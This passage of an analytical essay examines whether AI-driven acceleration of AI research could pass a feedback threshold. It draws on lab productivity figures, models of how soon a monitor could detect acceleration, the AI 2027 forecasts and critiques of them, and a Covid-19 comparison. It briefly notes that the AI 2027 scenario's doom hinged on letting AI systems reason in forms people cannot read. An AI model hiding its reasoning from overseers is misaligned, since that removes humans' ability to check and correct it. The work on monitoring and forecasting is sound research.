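The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, whereas technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is 4% per point. The Anthropic survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. And if labour accounts for only a third of research effort, making every employee four times as productive multiplies the total by 1.6, which is 3% per point.

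Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Extra code is worth less when experiments or good ideas are scarce, so few people would treat the eightfold rise in code as an eightfold rise in research. Even that reading would give 13% a point, just short of the threshold.

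The value of r is just as uncertain. The table keeps the 9% estimate and the growth of research effort fixed and varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Threshold per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
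| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The tenfold figure from the Epoch AI essay on training efficiency is enough to reverse the conclusion, but recent scores give a reason to doubt it in this calculation. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If each factor of e adds 6.5 points, scores should rise by 16 to 18 points a year with threefold algorithmic progress, and by 24 or 25 with tenfold progress. According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose by about 14 points between March 2025 and March 2026, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. Either algorithms improved more slowly than tenfold, or a factor of e is worth less than 6.5 points, and both possibilities weaken the loop.

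Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, r would fall to about 0.73 and the threshold would rise to 21%. The pace cannot last, because a share cannot exceed 100%, and one that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less.

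That spending share offers a second way to estimate the hardest link, from capability to research effort. If companies spend efficiently, the elasticity equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the loop would reach its threshold only if more than half of all research spending went on running AI, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. The 9% figure requires a share of at least 29%. No laboratory had published that share when the paper appeared, and γ may have risen since 2023.

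The most important weakness is probably that 9% is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the logarithm of the productivity gain grew in proportion to the square of the points added, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the last point would add 17%, which is above the threshold. This path and a steady 9% would both fit the data on the endpoints.

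### Accelerations that are narrow or temporary

An acceleration in AI research need not show up in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Most economic output depends on broad capabilities, including the ability to do work whose quality is hard to check. Algorithm design, coding and much of mathematics give quick, clear feedback, so AI could improve rapidly at these while improving slowly at messier jobs. A finance ministry watching productivity statistics might then miss an acceleration that was obvious inside the laboratories. A general index such as the ECI averages over many kinds of task, so it could also understate the acceleration.

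Some accelerations would also end quickly. If half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI cannot improve, AI can at most halve the total cost. Similarly, low-level code that already reaches 50% of a chip's possible speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt. The measured strength of the loop may be well above 1 during the spurt.

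### Generation time

Even an exact measurement of the AI feedback loop over a limited period could neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless the form of the equation is known. Ord explains that a singularity depends on the whole future course of progress, both in continuous equations and in mathematical models where feedback comes in steps. Most forecasts use continuous equations, which assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next, but real feedback comes in steps. A company trains an AI model, the model helps researchers design its successor, and the company then trains the successor. Generation time is the length of one such cycle.

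Let Tₙ be the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, so that infinitely many trips fit before some date.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If every trip takes at least a day, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity however large the improvements become. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. If A's yearly increase is proportional to A squared, A follows a hyperbola in continuous time, but with steps of fixed length it grows double exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

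Ord uses two imaginary loops to show how sharply the two conditions differ. In one, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. The table shows both paths from a starting value of 1.

| | Trips take 1/n, A multiplied by 2^A | Trips take 1/n^1.01, A gains 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by four trips | 2.08 | 2.07 |
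| A after four trips | a number with 620 digits | 3.1 |
| A at time 50 | far larger still | about 70 |
| Time at which A becomes infinite | never | 100.6 |

By the long-run test, only the right-hand loop explodes. Anyone living through the first few units of time would worry about the other one.

Both sums depend on every future trip, so Ord treats a measured elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as only limited evidence against it. Even growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% to 30% in successive months do not imply a singularity. If they kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would always be finite.

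Ord thinks generation times will probably hit a floor. Growth would then speed up while AI shortened the loop from human to machine pace, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off when AI approached some limit. A measured acceleration could therefore be a transition from one steady growth rate to a faster one. A floor makes a singularity less likely, but Ord warns that it does not make the slower paths safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year with no change in the shape of the curve. In the fixed-delay model of Li and colleagues, which rules out a singularity, the logarithm of A still eventually doubles about every 6.4 months when the delay is three months and r is 1.39.

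### How long a monitor would have to wait

In October 2026, Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the normal rate, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a set number of improvements, the observer must choose between the two hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

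Acceleration is hard to detect because the waiting times between improvements are random. A few short waits could be luck, whereas under acceleration the waits tend to keep getting shorter. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount ℓ, an observer needs about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3) improvements to detect the acceleration. Evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements observed, so an acceleration one eighth as strong takes only four times as many improvements to detect.

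The next table applies their test to their usual gap of 0.39 between λ and β, and to the gap of 0.1 from the earlier ten-doublings example.

| Gap λ − β | Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Total gain by then | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 9% |
| 0.39 | 5% | about 46 | about 9-fold | 42% |
| 0.1 | doubling | about 20 | a millionfold | 25% |

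In the top row, the singularity comes after 19 months on average, and the observer can decide only when less than two months remain. With many small improvements, the observer can decide much earlier, with about seven of 17 months left. A public record of a few major model releases is closer to the top row. A laboratory's internal log of individual advances might be closer to the middle row, although what counts as one improvement is partly a modeling choice.

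Real monitors would do worse because they do not know the normal rate or how strong the acceleration might be. Li and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that not knowing the normal rate means a monitor needs about 1.6 times as many small improvements. If the acceleration can be arbitrarily weak, no test based on a fixed number of improvements reliably detects it.

Waiting for statistical proof could therefore leave too little time to respond. In the model with doublings and a gap of 0.39, a response that takes a year to prepare has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The illustration begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so a government that started preparing then would already be too late to have that chance.

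### Pretraining loss and capability scores

No record published in 2026 meets the conditions of that test, but several could shift the odds. The table shows what each would look like if computing power and staff grew no faster than before.

| Measurement | Loop below the threshold | Loop above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | a faster fall after a new method, then a return to a steady rate | efficiency gains that keep speeding up |
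| Capability scores | straight lines, with a bend when a developer adopts a new method | a line that keeps curving upwards |
| Success of AI agents at research tasks | rises, but the remaining tasks hold research back | rises, and each new model speeds research up by a larger factor |
| Research productivity | takes more than 4.5 ECI points to double | doubles within 4.5 ECI points |

The most striking of these records is the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026,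 about seven times as fast.

That could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, but it also fits a recovery from earlier failures. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used idle capacity for larger runs. This explanation doesn't require AI assistance to have contributed anything.

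The backlog alone explains only part of the change. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 over nine months. At the old rate, two years of missed progress plus nine months of ordinary progress would lower it by about 0.06, or half as much. The rest would have to come from larger training runs or from an old rate that was unusually low because of the failures, and both are plausible. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing each model's training compute.

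The curve after February is also hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain fit it with a straight line, which looks like a new steady rate but could also reflect accelerating efficiency, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. If loss fell with the tenth root of effective compute, for example, going from 1.0 to 0.9 would take 2.9 times as much compute, and going from 0.9 to 0.8 would take a further 3.2 times. Ord makes the general point that whether progress looks faster than exponential often depends on the scale.

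Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

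The broader indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, the fragments of text they produce. A model might improve at predicting the next token without improving as much at long reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, the loss record overstates how much better the models have become at research, which is the improvement that matters for the loop.

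Capability scores did accelerate earlier. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for models trained to reason at length and one for other models. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. A switch to a new training method explains this pattern better than a feedback loop that strengthens with every model.

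nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, extends the argument to individual companies. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for the later change, but each company's rate doubled once, which is what would happen if Anthropic had simply adopted the same kind of training later.

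METR also examined unreleased Anthropic models on a company-specific version of the index and found a trend of about 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. According to METR, a jump alone does not fit well. Some lasting speed-up therefore seems likely, but there are too few models to tell whether the trend is a steeper straight line, which is compatible with a loop below the threshold, or the start of a curve.

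### Developers' figures on automated research

Measures of research activity reflect the feedback loop more directly. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not speed up as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

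The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows where some of the bottlenecks are. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models, a failure rate that Udinmwen (2026) stresses in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*.

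A doubling of the success rate in seven months is rapid, but it would be unsurprising on either side of the threshold. It measures how much work agents can do, but not how much faster algorithms improve as a result. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so the mix of tasks may change as agents get better. If the tasks agents fail at are essential, success on other tasks adds less and less, as in the weak-link models.

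Spending is more informative, because it bears on the share of the research budget that goes to running AI, which Cunningham and colleagues could not find. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is no longer small compared with a salary. But the company's own cost is probably below the list price, and it also spends heavily on experiments, so the figure is not evidence that running AI takes more than half of the research budget.

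Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. Besides reporting the fourfold gain and the eightfold rise in merged code, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is evidence that AI is starting to help with research judgement, which many people had expected to remain a human bottleneck. But the win rate does not measure how much the better decisions help, and a company that makes better choices may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

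Together, the records make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research. They fit a loop below the threshold at least as well as one above it, but they cannot rule out the latter, partly because the tests are reaching their limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing evaluations struggle to track the abilities most relevant to the loop, among others.

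### What laboratories could report

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share without revealing how their models work. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending divides between staff, experiments, data and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The growth rates of efficiency and spending would give r. The share spent on running AI would help estimate the return to capability, and a randomised trial that gave some teams a newer model than others would measure that return more directly.

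Ord would also track generation times, and suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report them, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If generation times stopped falling, growth would be more likely to settle at a steady rate, though possibly a very fast one. Rapidly falling generation times would be a warning even if capability scores still followed a straight line.

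OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He published them anyway because he considered shared safety measures more urgent, and Anthropic released its own loss curve within weeks. A dated log of individual algorithmic gains, measured at a constant scale of training, would be more commercially sensitive than a loss curve, but also more useful for detecting an acceleration early. A company could give the log to a confidential evaluator instead of publishing it.

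## AI 2027: a scenario built on shrinking doubling times

The general public encountered AI acceleration as a story before most of these measurements existed. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional company automates its programming by March 2027 and builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) before the end of the year. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The project supported the story's date with a model that has a knife-edge threshold, which readers could not have found from the story alone.

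### Ten times the first doubling

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do all the programming of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes in 80% of its attempts. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of working time, and Lifland thought it would need ten years of working time. Those horizons are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes.

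Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10% less, the total is:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. This is Solomonoff's sum with 0.9 in place of one half. In the other two branches, the horizon stays finite. The table gives the months needed from March 2025, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

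| | Each doubling 10% shorter | Same length | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of a month and a half | 29 | 45 | 72 |
| Horizon of ten years | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| Infinite horizon | 45 | never | never |

Raising the required time horizon from a month and a half to ten years adds eight months to the forecast if doubling times shrink, but eight years if they lengthen. Nobody knew what horizon would be enough, and Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. If doubling times shrink, this uncertainty hardly matters, because reaching even 1,200 years takes only 41 months. The rate of shrinkage matters far more. The horizon becomes infinite in 7.5 years if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and in 37.5 years if each takes 1% less.

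METR's data gave the starting horizon and a loose estimate of the doubling time, about seven months over 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024. They contained very little evidence about the 10% shrinkage, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave no range for it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with Lifland's median inputs and research speed-ups included, the model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings shrink and 20 months later, in September 2028, if they don't.

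Lifland preferred the other method, which depends less on it. He first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added months for each remaining difficulty, such as working without outside feedback. Most of these inputs were judgements about systems that did not exist yet. His median forecast was December 2028.

### titotal's critique and the project's replies

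The fullest criticism came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly targeted the branch in which doubling times shrink. titotal pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite in this branch depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, so it stays the same even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond. A Reddit user had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely date was still mid-2026.

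The project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. This fairly answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain why the rate should be 10%.

titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six more curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. The project liked this part of the critique and said it "would have been very at home on our own blog".

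Lifland defended shrinking doubling times with two arguments in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. The first is that the horizon is defined relative to people, so an AI that outperformed them at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, doublings must eventually get easier. The second is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns them for one-year projects has learned much of what two-year projects need.

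Both arguments make it plausible that doubling times shrink at some point, but neither implies that they had begun to shrink when the time horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that shrinkage becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he accepted that the formula is probably too aggressive at short ones. The project nevertheless decided that it should have given shrinkage a probability above 45%. It also lowered the central rate of shrinkage from 10% to 8% per doubling, so the formula reaches an infinite horizon after 12.5 times the first doubling time instead of 10.

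The table gives titotal's other main points, with replies from the longer version of the project's response.

| Criticism | Reply and correction |
|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model implies that AI tools slowed research down in 2022 | Accepted as a coding error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI sped up research 3.06-fold instead of the intended 1.87-fold. The fix delays the median by nine months |
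| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | Accepted. It was a simplified curve, meant to have doublings that shrink by 15%, and it contained an error of its own |
| The "exponential" branch also accelerates, because AI speeds up research | The project added a qualification to the text |
| The simulation does not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores | Forecasters had adjusted that curve by judgement. The project clarified this and dropped RE-Bench from its next model |
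| Eleven data points cannot support nine or more parameters | Rejected. Forecasters who left factors out would have to allow for them by intuition |

The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, with a few of the project's own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. An adviser who had repeated the original date would have had to revise it by more than two years, but could reasonably have kept any advice to be ready for 2027.

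The largest single correction was to allow for diminishing returns to research, which delayed the median by 13 months. The original model in effect used Romer's assumption that β is zero, and the forecasters had not realised that they were making it.

Other readers disagreed about how much the faults mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but objects to the word "bad" in its title and to how closely titotal expects the curves to match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using rough models, although its writer had set the chance of shrinking doublings to about zero when trying out the simulation.

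titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model this weak, and should prefer plans that survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts a law degree and ignores AI is in effect assuming that it will not transform legal work soon. Both sides recommend robust plans, so what they really disagree about is whether superhuman coders in 2027 belong among the futures that a plan must survive. A 30% chance is enough to include them, and so is a much smaller one if the harm could be severe.

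### Research taste and a second threshold

In December 2025, the project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, in which AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Research taste is skill in choosing research directions and in selecting and interpreting experiments. The project thinks research taste would drive most of a software intelligence explosion, because computing power for experiments would be scarce and better taste gets more out of each experiment.

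Better taste alone keeps research accelerating only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In that case, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes less time than the one before, so the ratio of the two times is below 1. The forecast published with *AI 2027* had a median ratio of about 0.7. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, a ratio of 1.2. The project's central case moved from below 1 to above 1 within nine months, mainly because the forecasters used historical data to re-estimate how quickly AI moves through the range of human ability.

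The uncertainty is still wide. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old median case. The new model also includes growth in computing power, so capabilities can rise quickly even when taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance of doing so within three years.

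With median inputs, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did with shrinking doubling times. The project attributes about two of those years to AI having a smaller effect on research before that point, and about one each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for experiments, and updated inputs. It says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence had. The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, switched from shrinking to constant doubling times and kept his other inputs, the date of automated coding moved five years later, to 2034.

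### Forecasts during 2026

The project's forecasts for its new milestone, the Automated Coder, then moved earlier. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for Lifland, from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August figures.

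| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 (80% range) | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

By August the forecasters had conceded that disagreement about shrinking doubling times could lead to "vastly different predictions", and they looked for measures that depend on it less. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

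If each of those doublings took 10% less time than the one before, they would take 18 months in total. If each took 10% more, they would take 25 months. On the time-horizon measure, with 16 doublings to go, the same choice moved the date by eleven years. The threshold is still there, but crossing it changes the date by only a few months because the new milestone is so close. The drawback is that nobody has measured uplift well. A METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, though METR warned that its figures were probably too low.

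*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed the forecasts again on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The project worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

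All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These dates no longer depend mainly on an accelerating curve. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace already puts a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, and an exponential fitted to staff reports of productivity gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

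The forecasts now depend heavily on METR's estimate of the overall pace, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold, the level the project uses for May 2026. A government would therefore learn more from a better measurement of the current pace than from more argument about the shape of the curve.

### One story or a distribution

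In April 2025 the forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder were later than the scenario's. Kokotajlo's was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of a group of professional forecasters working with them was 2033. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but his median had moved later by publication. In November 2025 the project added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were "somewhat longer".

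Both statements can be true because a delay has no upper limit. Some of the probability is spread thinly over many later years, so the most likely year comes before the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A reader who read only the story could easily miss this, and the title names only one year.

Some readers were in a position to act, including US Vice-President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's work. When asked about pausing AI development, he worried that China might not pause too. His answer was based on the rivalry between states that the story dramatises, not on how fast doubling times shrink.

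Press reports of revisions also tended to reduce a distribution to one number. AI Productivity opened its report on the April 2026 update with "Eighteen months", the change in Kokotajlo's median. That change is less than half the width of the 80% range he gave in August, and Lifland's range covered 43 years. The December 2025 revision was also easy to misread. The project announced that its model's date had moved by three to five years, but Kokotajlo's own median had moved only from 2028 to late 2029, because the forecasters had never relied on the model alone.

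Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a story anyway because they think vague forecasts are hard to check or prepare for. They compare their work to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no war would follow the script. Scott Alexander, who wrote most of the story's prose, hoped that researchers debating whether to let AI systems reason in a form people cannot read would recognise the choice that doomed humanity in the scenario, which they could do even if the forecast date were wrong.

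Concrete predictions also let people check whether a forecast was too fast or too slow, which is hard to do with a vague one. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. In November 2026 they calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

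The critics' most useful findings, however, came from the published model and its code. The 10% shrinkage, the coding error and the missing diminishing returns do not appear in the narrative. Someone who debated only the story would have argued about spies and company politics and missed the shrinkage rate, which determines whether the horizon becomes infinite in 2028 or never does.

*AI 2027* has two endings that follow the same technical acceleration but differ in what people decide. In one the companies race, and in the other they slow down. A third version, in which doubling times stopped shrinking and the superhuman coder arrived in late 2028 or after 2030, would have taken more work but shown readers what the date depended on. The project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, avoids one source of confusion because Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction.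 In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

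## Covid-19: deciding around a reproduction number of one

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments faced a knife-edge threshold in the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. The United Kingdom published estimates of R for two and a half years, and a public inquiry later examined how ministers used scientific advice. The delay that the inquiry criticised most sharply came in March 2020, when nobody doubted that R was above 1. Officials had misjudged how many people already had the virus and how little time was left to act.

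### Ten generations on either side of one

If R is 2, then 1,000 infections cause 2,000 more, which cause 4,000. If R is 0.5, they cause 500 and then 250. A constant R above 1 produces exponential growth, slower in form than the hyperbolic growth of the AI models, and immunity eventually ends it. (R is a different quantity from r, the returns to software research, though both have their threshold at 1.)

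The table starts from 1,000 infections. It assumes an average gap of 6.5 days between a person's infection and the infections that person causes (the generation time), so ten generations take just over nine weeks.

| | R = 0.9 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections in the tenth generation | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
| Total over ten generations | 5,900 | 10,000 | 17,500 |
| Pace | halves in 6 weeks | constant | doubles in 7 weeks |

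If a minister believed that R was 0.9 when it was 1.1, and discovered the mistake three weeks later, infections would have grown by about a third. With R at 2.4, the same delay would multiply infections about 17-fold. Uncertainty about whether R is above or below 1 therefore does the least harm when R is close to 1, which is also when that uncertainty is most likely.

The minister also needs to know how many people have the virus. For about 18 weeks, an epidemic that starts with 50,000 new infections per generation and an R of 0.9 produces more infections than one that starts with 1,000 and an R of 1.1.

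### Mitigation and suppression in Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), which compared policies that would leave R above one with policies that would push it below one. The team simulated individual people meeting in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They assumed that R would be 2.4 without precautions or immunity, tested values from 2.0 to 2.6, and assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that if nobody changed their behaviour, which they called unlikely, 81% of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die.

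Mitigation would lower R but leave it above 1. In the most effective version, sick people would isolate, their households would quarantine, and people over 70 would avoid contact with others. This would halve deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for intensive care by two thirds, but demand would still reach eight times what hospitals could supply. Suppression would push R below 1. It would require the whole population to reduce its contacts, and schools would probably have to close.

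A government can lift mitigation measures after a few months, because by then so many people are immune that the epidemic dies out. Suppression leaves most people susceptible, so infections rebound once the measures stop. A government would have to keep suppressing the virus until it had a vaccine, which Ferguson and colleagues thought might take 18 months or more. In their model, pushing the reproduction number below one would save hundreds of thousands of lives, but nobody knew how long a government would have to keep it there. Ferguson's team recommended suppression for Britain but warned that it might not succeed in the long run.

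They also simulated restrictions that switch on and off. In the version below, distancing starts when hospitals diagnose more than 100 new intensive care cases in a week, and stops when the weekly number falls to 25. Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive care beds.

| R without precautions | Deaths with no measures | Peak beds, schools open | Peak beds, schools also close | Deaths, schools also close | Share of time under distancing, schools also close |
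|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 3,500 | 1,300 | 8,300 | 61% |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 7,700 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 66% |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 11,000 | 1,800 | 13,000 | 77% |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 16,000 | 1,800 | 16,000 | 84% |

If schools stay open, hospitals cope when R starts at 2.0 but not when it starts at 2.2, and the modellers considered both values plausible. If schools close too, hospitals cope throughout the plausible range, and a higher R only makes the restrictions last longer. The timing of action matters more than the exact value of R. At an R of 2.4, waiting for 400 intensive care cases a week instead of 100 before acting triples deaths to 39,000, whereas moving from the lowest R to the highest roughly doubles them.

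### March 2020

Ministers had heard early on that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. At first the government aimed to slow the spread, as in mitigation. At a 2023 hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, its lead counsel said that Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, had emailed a Downing Street adviser on 10 March with a paper on the timing and triggering of restrictions, and wanted the prime minister to see it. By 12 March the attempt to contain the virus had failed. According to the BBC's Hugh Pym, the inquiry found that scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they did not know how far the virus had spread. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, also preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted there was a pandemic.

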